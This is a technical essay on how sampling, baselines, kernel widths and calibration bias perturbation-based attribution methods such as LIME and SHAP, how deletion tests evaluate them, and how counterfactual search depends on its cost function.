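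GLIME-Binomial draws its samples from the reweighted distribution described earlier, which at a width of 0.25 keeps each super-pixel with probability 0.9999999. In 400 samples of a picture with 40 super-pixels, the expected number of removals is 0.002, so nearly every run consists of 400 copies of the original picture. A regression on identical copies cannot separate the effects of the super-pixels, so it gives them all the same weight, and the top 20 depend on how the software breaks ties. If it breaks them the same way each time, the result looks extremely stable.

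The Jaccard indices that Tan and colleagues report for GLIME-Binomial fit this reading:

| Kernel width σ | Chance of removing a given super-pixel | Index, 256 samples | Index, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Stability is nearly perfect when the samples contain almost no perturbations and falls as real perturbations appear. The fit is not exact, because pure ties would give an index of 1 even with few samples, and the software may differ from the published formula. But even with the extra factor of two in the exponent, 400 samples would include only about five removals, too few to rank 40 super-pixels.

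The other variant, GLIME-Gauss, adds Gaussian noise to the picture and had an index between 0.88 and 0.90 with 256 samples at all four widths. Its stability is more meaningful because its samples differ from one another. However, it is closely related to SmoothGrad, so its weights do not measure the effect of removing a super-pixel.

Finding LIME's weights at such a narrow width doesn't require random sampling. With p this close to 1, each weight is the effect of removing one super-pixel, so 20 super-pixels take 21 queries, one for the original picture and one for each removal. LIME's usual sampling produces any given one of these pictures about once in a million draws.

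### What the sample bounds can and cannot establish

Tan and colleagues also prove how many samples are enough to bring the weights close to their long-run values. Their main text and appendix give different formulas for LIME. The table leaves out the constants and the terms for tolerance and confidence, and shows the value of the rest for 20 super-pixels and a width of 0.25.

| Bound | Growth with d and σ | Approximate size |
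|---|---|---|
| LIME, main text | d⁹ · 2^(8d) · e^(8/σ²) | 10¹¹⁵ |
| LIME, appendix | d⁵ · 2^(4d) · e^(4/σ²) | 10⁵⁸ |
| GLIME-Binomial | d⁵ · e^(4/σ²) | 10³⁴ |

The proof in the appendix gives the smaller exponents. The main-text version is still true, since a larger sample is also enough, but it makes the gap between the two methods look wider than the proof does.

Tan and colleagues conclude from these bounds that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME. But the bounds can't show that one method needs more samples than the other, because each gives a number of samples that is enough, and a method may need far fewer. The rarity of pictures with only one super-pixel removed is much better evidence that LIME converges slowly at this width.

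Mardaoui and Garreau prove a similar bound for text and acknowledge that it becomes unreasonably large for long documents or narrow kernels. For their Yelp review of 35 distinct words, the bound exceeds 10⁸³ samples at the default kernel width, although the average weights matched the theory with only 5,000 samples.

### Choosing features from the samples that estimate them

LIME's original procedure selects features with the Lasso and then estimates their weights from the same perturbations. This causes selection bias, because a feature is more likely to be selected when noise exaggerates its weight.

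Suppose a document contains the words A and B from the AND model and 20 words that the model ignores, and the explainer uses 100 samples. The ignored words have true weights of zero, and their estimated weights have standard errors of 0.05, so the largest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.11 in size. A list of the top five words will usually show A and B at around 0.5, followed by three ignored words whose weights average about 0.09 in size and look to a reader like small but real effects.

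An ordinary significance test doesn't solve this. For a word chosen in advance, a weight of 0.11 with a standard error of 0.05 has a p-value of about 0.03. But if the explainer tests 20 words that the model ignores at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

Selection also exaggerates real effects. If a word has a true weight of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05, and the explainer lists only words whose estimated weight exceeds 0.10 in absolute value, the word is listed in 16% of runs. Its average estimated weight in those runs is 0.124, about two and a half times the true value.

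Running LIME many times and averaging the word's weight over the runs in which it appeared doesn't help, because every one of those runs has passed the same filter. More runs only bring the average closer to 0.124. Counting the word as zero whenever it is missing gives an average of 0.02, which is too low. The average converges to 0.05 only if it includes the estimated weight from every run, so the software has to store weights that it does not show.

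If the model ignores a word, the positive and negative errors in the word's estimated weight cancel in the average when the list shows features of both signs. When the list shows only features that support the prediction, the word's weight averages 0.12 across the runs that select it.

Counterfactual search also selects the best of many candidates, but querying the model once with that candidate shows whether it gives the chosen output. Attribution has no equivalent check, because a weight is an average over many inputs.

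### Fresh samples and stopping rules

The simplest way to correct inflated weights is to select the features with one batch of perturbations and estimate their weights with another, because chance errors in the first batch don't affect the second. If a word that the model ignores was selected with a weight of 0.11, its weight in the second batch will be zero on average. The second batch must contain newly drawn perturbations, because a deterministic model would return the same outputs for the old ones.

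Drawing fresh samples either doubles the number of queries or, if the explainer splits a fixed budget in half, makes the standard errors about 41% larger. A word the model ignores can still appear on the list, though fresh samples make it much easier to recognise as unimportant.

S-LIME concentrates on making the list reproducible. The Lasso adds features one at a time, each time taking the feature most correlated with the part of the output that the surrogate doesn't yet fit. Before each addition, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates. The estimated gap between them must exceed

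z_α · √(2v/n)

where n is the number of samples, v is the variance of the gap for a single sample, and z_α is the normal cut-off for significance level α. The 2 is there because a repeated run would have its own noise as well. If the gap is too small, S-LIME estimates how many samples would make it significant and starts again with that number. For example, a p-value of 0.30 after 1,000 samples calls for about 9,800 samples to reach the 5% level.

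With a cap of 10,000 samples, S-LIME selected the same top four features in every run on the breast-cancer case, and its index for the top five was 0.85. For the two sepsis patients, Zhou and colleagues raised the cap to 100,000. The top-five index rose from 0.26 to 1.0 for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for the other. This took up to 100 times the original number of queries.

The test works worst when two features matter equally. In "A AND B", both weights are exactly 1/2, so no number of samples gives a reproducible order, and S-LIME keeps sampling until it reaches the cap. Reporting a tie would arguably be more faithful.

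S-LIME compares only the top two candidates by default, because Zhou and colleagues found that a correction for testing all the others was unnecessary in practice. Larger samples also reduce selection bias, but they don't remove it if the same samples are used both to choose the features and to estimate their weights. The test checks only repeatability, or whether another run would probably choose the same feature, so an explainer with a badly chosen baseline could easily pass.

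### Prior knowledge

More samples are not always affordable. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, found that an explanation of the image network Inception V3 had to stay at around 100 samples to finish within 20 seconds on their setup. Three such explanations of a picture of a Bernese mountain dog were noticeably different. Their method adds prior knowledge, an estimate of the weights from some other source. For a single standardised feature with constant closeness weight w, the result is

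weight = k/(k + wn) · prior + wn/(k + wn) · sample estimate

where k is the strength of the prior, measured in samples. If k is 200 and w is 1, the prior supplies two-thirds of the answer at 100 samples and one-sixth at 1,000. LIME's ridge penalty is the special case in which the prior is zero for every feature. In the image example with tiny closeness weights, wn is almost nothing compared with k, so that zero prior supplies nearly the whole answer.

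Zhao and colleagues repeated explanations of house-price predictions 200 times and measured how well the rankings agreed. A zero prior whose strength was fitted from the samples gave no better agreement than LIME, but informative priors raised agreement substantially. In some settings, agreement fell at first as they added samples, then rose. It started high because, with almost no samples, every run returns the prior, so the rankings agree perfectly but contain no information about the prediction.

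They also tested accuracy in a case with a known answer. Attackers can train a traffic-sign classifier to make a chosen mistake whenever a picture contains a small trigger, so a faithful explanation of that mistake should highlight the trigger. The prior came from NeuralCleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct such triggers. The scores below measure how much the highlighted area overlapped with the real trigger, from 0 to 1.

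| Source of the explanation | BadNet attack | TrojanAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |

The gains are small, but they appear even for BadNet, where the prior missed the trigger completely (though it was close to the trigger in the example that Zhao and colleagues show). They acknowledge that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", and that nobody can be certain whether a prior is good. A prior that comes from explanations of similar inputs also poses a problem for testing faithfulness, because it pulls an unusual prediction towards the usual explanation, and unusual predictions may be the ones that most need explaining.

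### Designed samples

Stadler and colleagues reduce the number of queries by choosing the perturbations instead of drawing them at random. They use D-optimal design, which places samples where they determine a regression's coefficients most precisely. With one numerical feature, the best design has two points, one on each side of the explained input. Querying the same two points repeatedly would add no information, so the method scatters the remaining samples near them.

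They tested this on a fifth-degree polynomial of one variable, with 11 explained points, 10 samples per explanation and 100 runs at each point. The designed samples gave a lower average error than LIME's random ones at 10 of the 11 points. At the other point, which was on the edge of the data, their error was about a third higher. But they chose the kernel widths with a procedure that runs LIME many times, which they note would be unsuitable for a model that takes a lot of computation to query. They leave feature selection for later work, so the test does not show how designed samples would affect which features are selected.

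Their design assumes that the error from approximating f by a straight line is negligible. When it isn't, a fixed design makes the same error in every run. The AND model shows how bad this can get. Suppose that an explainer has three features, A, B and C, and tries to save queries by using only four of the eight combinations:

| A | B | C | Output of "A AND B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 1 |
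| on | off | off | 0 |
| off | on | off | 0 |
| off | off | on | 0 |

With this design, the regression gives all three features a weight of 1/2, although the model ignores C. Each feature is on in half the rows and no two features are correlated, but C is on exactly when A and B are in the same state, so it matches the part of the output that a linear surrogate cannot express using A and B alone. Every run returns the same weights, and the surrogate fits all four samples perfectly. Random sampling would have made the weight of C noisy, but it would have averaged zero. Using all eight combinations gives C a weight of exactly zero but requires twice as many model evaluations.

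### Testing a region after selecting it

Analysts cannot always collect a fresh sample. A hospital may have only one scan of a patient and want to know whether the area a network highlights contains anything unusual. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, address this with selective inference, which corrects a p-value for how the analyst chose the hypothesis.

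Suppose that one of the earlier weights has a standard error of 0.05 and that the explainer shows it only if its absolute value exceeds 0.10. If the true weight is zero, the chance of an estimate above 0.11 in absolute value is about 0.03. But among the zero-effect weights that the explainer shows, 61% are above 0.11, so an estimate of 0.11 has a corrected p-value of 0.61. An estimate of 0.20 would still have a corrected p-value of about 0.001.

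Miwa and colleagues apply the same reasoning to class activation maps, which use a network's internal values to highlight the parts of an image that support a class. They compare the average brightness of the highlighted region with that of the same region in a reference image, such as a healthy brain. The calculation considers only images for which the network would have highlighted exactly the same region. Finding those images is feasible even for a large network, because the test needs to vary the images only along a single line and many networks consist of pieces that are linear along it. Software can therefore work out the intervals on which the region stays the same.

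In one brain scan without a tumour, the uncorrected p-value was 0.00 and the corrected one was 0.43. In a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00. Miwa and colleagues also generated 1,000 pairs of pure-noise images at each of four sizes. The uncorrected test produced too many false positives, while the corrected test kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%. A Bonferroni correction also controlled false positives, but it detected the fewest real differences because it allows for every region the network might have chosen, and an image of n pixels has 2ⁿ possible regions.

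*Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) extends the approach to networks that take graphs as input, and restricts the calculation to inputs that would lead to the same selected subgraph. *si4onnx* (2025) is a Python package for selective inference in deep-learning models.

Miwa and colleagues test whether the highlighted region differs from the reference, assuming that the scan itself contains random noise with a known normal distribution. A low p-value is evidence of a real difference in the image, but it doesn't show that the network relied on that difference. In LIME, the noise comes from the choice of perturbations, and the leftover term need not be normal. For "A AND B", it is always either +1/4 or −1/4. The standard selective tests for features chosen by the Lasso assume normal noise too. Since LIME can always draw more perturbations,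 it is usually easier to re-estimate the selected weights from fresh samples than to correct the old estimates.

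## How the choice of perturbation biases weights and tests

Drawing more samples brings attribution weights closer to their long-run values, but those values depend on how the explainer perturbs the input. A poorly chosen baseline or kernel width, or perturbations unlike anything in the training data, can make them misleading, and rerunning the explainer will then give similarly misleading weights. Most tests of attributions also perturb inputs, so their results can be misleading for the same reasons.

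### Features that match the baseline

Suppose an image classifier recognises a black cat mainly by its fur, and the explainer removes super-pixels by painting them black. This leaves the fur unchanged, so removing it doesn't affect the output. As the number of samples grows, the fur's weight therefore tends to zero under any kernel, even though the classifier depends on it. A grey baseline causes the same problem for grey objects. LIME's option of filling each super-pixel with its own average colour causes it for any evenly coloured patch, whatever the colour.

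Such matches are common in some kinds of data. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out patches of brain scans and noted that some were already black.

Drawing replacements from the data avoids this problem because most draws differ from the original value. But in a linear model, the effects of draws above and below the average cancel out, so a feature at its average value still gets a SHAP weight of zero.

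### Bins and kernel width

The table version of LIME compares the bin that contains the input's value with the other bins. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out the long-run weights of a simplified version for a linear model with coefficients aⱼ. Their formula amounts to

βⱼ = aⱼ · (average of xⱼ inside the input's bin − average of xⱼ outside it)

where both averages count each sample by its closeness weight. Since aⱼ is the model's partial derivative with respect to feature j, the weights are proportional to the partial derivatives, and a feature that the model ignores gets zero. However, the factor in brackets differs from feature to feature, and in this version it depends on the kernel width.

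For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, the two features should have weights of equal size and opposite sign. In one example with a kernel width of 1, the weights were 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, only the second weight fell to zero. As the kernel narrows, the centre of the weighted samples moves from the average of the data towards the input. If this centre passes through the middle of a feature's bin, the averages inside and outside the bin are equal at that width, and the feature disappears from the explanation.

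The default software behaves differently. It measures distance by counting how many features have left their bins, so it treats a neighbouring bin and a distant one alike. For this version, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found that the kernel width has no effect on the weights of a linear model. The number of bins does, though. Take a feature with a coefficient of 1 whose values are spread evenly between −10 and 10:

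| Value of the feature | Weight with four bins | Weight with five bins |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3.3 | 0 |

With five bins, 1 and −1 both fall in the middle bin, whose average equals the average of the other four. Garreau and von Luxburg found that going from four bins to five brought all ten weights of a ten-feature linear model close to zero. With four bins, changing the value from 1 to −1 reverses the sign of the weight, although the model has the same slope everywhere.

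For nonlinear models, the kernel width also affects the weights in the default software. Changing it can reverse the sign of a weight, as in the fever example, and Garreau and von Luxburg saw this happen with a model trained on wine data. They recommend wide kernels and consider the default width for tabular data satisfactory.

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) measured how often LIME weights change sign in practice when the kernel width changes. They trained a random forest on 80% of the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 applicants and 20 features. They then ran LIME on the rest, once with the kernel width set to the median distance between pairs of applicants and once with half that width. The sign differed between the two widths for 20% of the weights.

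The 20% is worrying, but the kernel may not have caused all of it. A weight with a true value of zero has a random sign in each run, so half of such weights would change sign between two runs at the same width. If 40% of the weights were close to zero, sampling noise alone could produce the 20%. Comparing two runs at the same width would have settled this, but Amoukou and Brunel describe no such comparison.

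Amoukou and Brunel also object that the perturbations include cases too different from the one being explained. Suppose a lender scores homeowners on their income and renters on their length of employment. Employment has no effect on a homeowner's score, but it still gets a weight because the Shapley calculation includes applications in which the homeowner has become a renter. If half of all applicants rent and the features are independent, that weight is a quarter of what employment would contribute for a renter. Amoukou and Brunel consider this a basic failure of a local explanation. The weight would mislead a homeowner who wants to know what to change, though it is a correct average over applications in which housing status can change too.

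Another of their examples is less convincing. They report nonzero LIME weights for two features whose coefficients they had set to zero everywhere. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that default LIME gives such features a weight of zero apart from sampling noise, so noise is the more likely explanation.

### When the model responds to the blanks

If a model was not trained on inputs with blanked-out parts, the blanks themselves may change its output, and the explainer then attributes that change to the features they cover. Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan in which an image model correctly finds a tumour. After they blank out irrelevant parts of the scan, the model predicts "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Researchers call this kind of systematic shift missingness bias.

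Suppose that blanking any patch lowers the tumour score by 0.02, in addition to the effect of losing the patch's content. Attribution weights are linear in the model's outputs, so every patch's weight rises by 0.02, even if the patch contains nothing relevant. This constant shift preserves the ranking of the patches. If the blank itself lowers the score more near the centre of the scan than near the edge, the ranking changes too.

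The usual measure of missingness bias takes a set of inputs, blanks each feature at random with a fixed probability, and compares how often the model predicts each class before and after:

bias = Σ q(c) · ln[q(c) / p(c)]

The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p, where p(c) is the share of original inputs that the model assigns to class c and q(c) is the share of blanked inputs it assigns to c. If a model labels 50% of the original scans "healthy" but 80% of the blanked ones, the bias is 0.19.

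The measure compares only totals, so the bias is zero if blanking changes as many predictions from tumour to healthy as from healthy to tumour. It can also count sensible behaviour as bias, such as predicting "healthy" when the blanks cover the tumour.

### Choosing better replacements

One remedy is to use replacements that disturb the model less. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing words from the input of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They removed the same randomly chosen words with each method and used accuracy to gauge how far the altered inputs were from what the model was trained on. Accuracy was highest when they blocked the model's attention to the removed words or replaced them with the mask symbol used in pretraining. Replacing words with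 vectors of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than using the mask symbol.

Filling the gaps with plausible words from another language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it seems like the most realistic option. This is probably because plausible words have meanings of their own. For example, filling the gap in "the film was ___" with "dull" replaces one piece of evidence with another.

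Realistic perturbations also matter for security. Sridhar and colleagues warn that a model can be built to look harmless under unrealistic ones, and more realistic sampling is a defence.

### Recalibrating the model on blanked inputs

Another remedy keeps the blanks and corrects the model's outputs for them. MCal, a method from Sridhar and colleagues, replaces the model's logits z (its raw class scores) with Wz + b. It chooses the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction for a blanked input matches the model's prediction for the original. With m classes, there are only m² + m numbers to fit, and the fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is global. Because the bias varies with the amount of blanking, Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each level, such as 10% or 20% of the features.

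MCal was tested on three sets of medical images, two sets of medical exam questions and three medical tables, and compared with retraining the model on blanked inputs. Retraining left a bias of 0.0007 on the brain scans, about 0.02 on the other two image sets, 0.15 to 0.17 on the exam questions, and about 0.006 on each table. MCal often left less bias with a fraction of the computation, and on one table it left only 0.00002. LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain-scan model also had better sufficiency scores after correction. Using models with built-in support for missing values was not a safe alternative, since this support seems to have increased the bias on two of the tables.

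However, MCal's training target is debatable. MCal fits the correction to reproduce the original prediction whatever the blanks cover, so a perfect fit would still give "tumour" after the tumour is blanked out. The correction cannot fully achieve this because it receives only the class scores, not the scan, but the training still pushes towards a model that ignores deletions. MCal also trains for something close to low bias on the measure above, so a low bias is good evidence that the correction works as intended, but weaker evidence that the resulting attributions are more faithful.

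In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) correct the model's confidence instead. When a model is well calibrated, its predictions with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. Their method, ReCalX, divides the logits by a number called a temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 2 lowers a two-class prediction from 88% to 73%. Ordinary temperature scaling fits one temperature on unperturbed inputs, whereas ReCalX fits one for each range of perturbation levels. In their experiments, they used 2,000 perturbed inputs, made from 200 originals, for each range.

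The table gives the largest calibration error at any perturbation level, again measured as a KL divergence. Zeros replaced the missing features for the image models, and average values replaced them for the credit models.

| Model and data | Uncorrected | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, photographs | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
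| Simple neural network, credit data | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |
| Tabular ResNet, credit data | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

Calibrating on unperturbed inputs made three of these four models worse under perturbation. ReCalX improved all four, though it barely helped the last.

Decker and colleagues also prove a bound on how far miscalibration can distort the weights for one input. With probability 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the actual weights and those of a perfectly calibrated model is at most twice the largest calibration error plus √(8 ln(1/δ)). For 95% probability, the last term alone is 4.9. But Shapley weights for a predicted probability lie between −1 and 1, so their mean squared difference can't exceed 4. The bound therefore doesn't constrain Shapley weights at that confidence level, and the evidence for ReCalX has to come from the experiments.

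In those experiments, explanations became more stable under small changes to the input. Features that ranked highly after the correction also contained more information about the true labels. On electricity data, removing the top three features and retraining raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original ranking.

ReCalX never changes which class has the highest score. This protects the model's decisions, but ReCalX therefore cannot undo the flip from "tumour" to "healthy" in the brain scan, which MCal might do. With either method, the explainer describes the corrected model, which is a drawback for someone auditing the deployed model. Correction makes more sense when the blanks serve only to estimate how much a feature matters on ordinary inputs.

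### Preferences that come from the method

Some distortions differ between attribution methods even when the model and the input are the same. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas. Because the labels were random, no position or symbol should have ranked as most important more often than any other. Kamp and colleagues recorded the top token for 1,000 test inputs in each of ten training runs, then measured how far the positions of these tokens were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1.

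| Method | BERT, full stops and commas | ModernBERT, full stops and commas |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The plain gradient, which involves no perturbation, had the strongest bias toward certain positions. The methods were also biased toward certain symbols. ModernBERT, the newer model, mostly had weaker position biases than BERT but stronger symbol biases.

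A method that favors the first position isn't necessarily wrong, since a network trained on random labels may still respond more to its first token because of its pretraining or its random starting weights. But such a dependence cannot explain why the methods disagree so much about the same network. At least some of the disagreement must come from the methods or from the different quantities they measure.

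Kamp and colleagues found smaller preferences on a real task, detecting statements about causes. They joined three sentences, either all stating a cause or none stating one, and tried all six orders. Explanations of BERT somewhat favoured the last sentence, especially when none stated a cause.

They also checked whether two standard tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, would reveal a problem with the plain gradient on the random labels. Both tests scored it at about zero, along with most of the other methods. The model's output hardly depended on any single token, so removing one had little effect whichever method chose it.

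### Deletion tests

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are deletion tests, which check a ranking of features by removing some of them. A typical test has five steps.

1. Rank the input's features by attribution weight.
2. Replace the highest-ranked few with a baseline.
3. Query the model and record how far the probability of the original class has fallen.
4. Replace more features, query again, and average the drops.
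5. Start again from the lowest-ranked features and compare the two averages.

If the ranking is faithful, the probability should fall quickly when the top features are removed first and slowly when the bottom features are removed first. Comprehensiveness uses steps 1 to 4. Sufficiency keeps the top features and removes everything else. Hase and colleagues remove 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words for comprehensiveness, keep the same percentages for sufficiency, and average each metric over the four percentages.

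Step 2 creates the same strange inputs as LIME and SHAP. Sara Hooker and colleagues objected in 2019 that performance might fall because information was lost or because the input was unfamiliar, and that the test cannot separate the two. Hase and colleagues find this objection incomplete because, for a particular trained model, there is no doubt about what caused the drop: the tester replaced the features and the output changed. They argue that a claim about how the model would have behaved if it had been trained on such inputs is a claim about a different model.

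Their own objection is based on people's expectation that an explanation will tell them what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures importance by replacing the word with the mask symbol. Every explanation compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask symbol alone, which was never an input in training. The output for the mask symbol therefore depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings, so two models that learned the same thing about every word could get different explanations.

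This seems the better argument, and it applies to attribution weights as much as to tests.

### Training on deletions, and retraining after them

Hase and colleagues address this by adding to the training data a copy of each example with most of the words randomly removed and the label unchanged. Averaged over six datasets, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.7 points, while accuracy on inputs with deleted words rose by up to 22.9 points.

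After this training, scores on the deletion tests often got much worse. Hase and colleagues used a simple search to find the words whose removal would lower the model's confidence most, and the search's comprehensiveness score fell by up to 24 points. They explain that when inputs are unfamiliar to a model, it is easy to find deletions that push its confidence to almost 0 or 1, so part of the earlier score reflected how unfamiliar the inputs were.

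Only someone who can train the model can use this solution. Training on copies that keep 5% of the words but have the original label also makes the model predict labels from very little text, which may change how it handles ordinary inputs.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different test, remove-and-retrain. The tester removes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its performance. Because the new model is trained on data with these features blanked out, a drop in accuracy is much better evidence that they contained useful information. The test needs new training runs for every method and amount of deletion, and Hase and colleagues point out that it evaluates explanations only in large sets.

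More importantly, retraining tests a different model from the one the attributions explain. The lender's model uses only the lower end of the applicant's FICO range, so a faithful attribution gives that end all the weight for credit score. When the tester removes the lower end and retrains, the new model uses the upper end instead, because the two always move together. Accuracy stays the same, so the lower end wrongly appears unimportant. An attribution that spread the weight over both ends would be wrong about the model, but it would score better once the tester removed both.

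The blanked areas can also leak information. If an explanation of cat pictures always selects the exact outline of the cat for blanking, a model retrained on the blanked pictures can recognise cats from the shape of the hole.

Remove-and-retrain therefore mainly tests which features are informative about the labels. Decker and colleagues' gain from 24% to 33% on the electricity data suggests that ReCalX finds more informative features, but the original model may not have relied on them.

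### A test that works for one class only

In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) show how missingness bias can distort a deletion test. They trained two kinds of neural network on four sets of time series, including engine recordings, and explained the predictions with five attribution methods. They then replaced half the values in each series, 2% at a time, once starting with the values ranked most important and once with those ranked least important. The score is the average gap between the two resulting curves. It is 1 for a perfect result, 0 if the order makes no difference, and negative if replacing the values ranked least important harms the prediction more.

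Occlusion, a method that covers parts of the series and records how the output changes, had one of the best scores, averaging 0.205 on the FordA dataset with zeros as replacements. Baer and colleagues then subtracted a penalty equal to half the gap between the two classes' scores, which left −0.001. With equal numbers of inputs from each class, one class must have scored about 0.41 and the other about zero.

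Baer and colleagues suspect that networks learn to associate certain replacement values with a class. If a network associates a flat stretch of zeros with class 0, replacing parts of a class 0 series with zeros will hardly lower its confidence, however important those parts were, so no ranking can score well on class 0. The average score also depends on the mix of classes. With the same network and attributions, the average would be about 0.37 if 90% of the test inputs came from the class that responds to deletion, and about 0.04 if 10% did.

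The choice of replacement values can reverse a test's result. On the Wafer dataset, the same occlusion attributions for one network scored 0.329 when the test replaced values with a local average and −0.164 when it replaced them with random noise.

The penalty is a useful warning sign, but it misses tests that fail equally for both classes, and it also applies when an attribution method really does explain one class better than the other. Baer and colleagues also note that in datasets with more than two classes, averaging over many class pairs may hide the effect.

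### Whether a deletion score favours methods that delete

Critics often argue that deletion tests favour explainers that perturb inputs in the same way as the test. This is true of the first deletion if an explainer ranks features by how much the output falls when it removes each one alone, and the test uses the same baseline. The first deletion then repeats the explainer's measurement, so no other ranking can produce a larger first drop. Another ranking could still produce larger drops in later deletions. In "A OR B", for example, when both features are present, this explainer gives each a weight of zero and may rank them below features with trivial effects.

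Baer and colleagues tested six kinds of replacement on eight combinations of dataset and network, and their results allow a rough check. The table shows how often occlusion scored best of the five methods.

| Replacement used in the test | Occlusion had the best score |
|---|---|
| Zero | 8 of 8 |
| Average of recent values | 7 of 8 |
| Same value with the opposite sign | 7 of 8 |
| Series maximum minus the value | 6 of 8 |
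| Uniform random values | 5 of 8 |
| Random values from a normal distribution | 4 of 8 |

Zero is a common default for occlusion. If Baer and colleagues used it, then by this argument occlusion should do best in the first row, and it does. In the last row, occlusion had a negative score in all four cases it did not win. But it also came first in most tests with other replacements, so a shared baseline cannot fully explain its success.

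Hase and colleagues' experiments distinguish between using the same perturbation as the test and optimising the test score directly. Their version of LIME blocked attention to words, as their tests did, and scored better than Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a baseline and the input. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, removing each method's top words lowered the model's confidence by an average of 82 points for LIME and 34 for Integrated Gradients. This result fits the argument, but it would also occur if LIME were simply more faithful.

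The study also tested random search, which draws sets of words at random, scores each with the test itself, and keeps the best. With about 1,000 model calls for each method, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. LIME used the same perturbations, so the advantage must come from optimising the score. On comprehensiveness, LIME won more often than it lost.

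Whether this discredits the score depends on what the explanation is meant to show. Random search on sufficiency returns a set of words that is meant only to keep the model's confidence high when the other words are removed. One query confirms whether it does, as with a counterfactual, so choosing the set by its score doesn't undermine the explanation. But a set of words that scores best on the deletion test may reveal very little about the average effects that attribution weights are meant to measure.

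## How counterfactual search works and what it guarantees

A counterfactual search tries many changed inputs but reports only one, the input with the smallest change it can find that gives the chosen output. A single query to the model is enough to check that output. Finding out whether a smaller change exists is much harder, and the size of a change depends on a distance function that someone has to choose.

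### The search step by step

Wachter and colleagues look for the changed input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the chosen output, d is the cost of the change, and λ sets how heavily missing the target counts against the cost. They suggest this cost:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much the feature varies in the data. Dividing by it makes a £1,000 change in income count for less if incomes vary widely.

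The search closely resembles training a neural network, except that it holds the network's parameters fixed and adjusts the input.

1. Start. Give x′ random values and set λ low.
2. Gradient step. Work out how the objective changes with each feature of x′, move the features slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeat until it stops falling. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, and report that other optimisers work equally well.
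3. Validity check. Query the model on x′ and compare its output with y′.
4. Adjustment. If the output is too far from the target, raise λ and return to step 2.
5. Restart. Repeat everything from other random starting points and keep the best result.

The restarts are meant to deal with local minima, points from which every small step makes the objective worse even though a better solution exists further away. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) describes the same problem for models that take graphs as input. Plain gradient descent tends to stay near the original graph, so its method adds a little noise at the start.

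Step 2 needs the model's gradients, so this search requires more than black-box access to the model. It also fails on decision trees, whose gradients are zero almost everywhere. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) report in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that researchers commonly use evolutionary methods for such models.

### The cost function decides which features move

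Suppose a lender's model accepts an applicant if 0.45·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ is at least 0.5, and the applicant's values are (1, 1). The score is 0.55, so the model accepts. (Wachter and colleagues want counterfactuals for favourable decisions too.) A counterfactual has to lower the score by 0.05 to reach the boundary, and then by any tiny amount more to get a refusal. The nearest boundary point depends on how we measure distance:

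| Cost of a change | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | −0.106 | −0.024 |
| Sum of absolute changes | −0.111 | 0 |
| Largest single change | −0.091 | −0.091 |

The shortest Euclidean path runs at right angles to the boundary, so each feature moves in proportion to its coefficient. If distance is instead the sum of absolute changes, only x₁ moves, because a unit change in x₁ lowers the score 4.5 times as much as a unit change in x₂. If distance is the largest single change, both features move equally far, because moving x₂ as far as x₁ adds no distance. *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formulas for all three directions.

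All three answers are correct for the same model and the same applicant. An applicant who receives the second would think the decision depended only on x₁, while one who receives the third would think both features mattered equally.

Dividing by the MAD changes the relative penalties on the two features again. The search will change x₂ alone if its MAD is more than 4.5 times that of x₁. Two lenders with identical models but different past applicants could therefore give the same person explanations that name different features.

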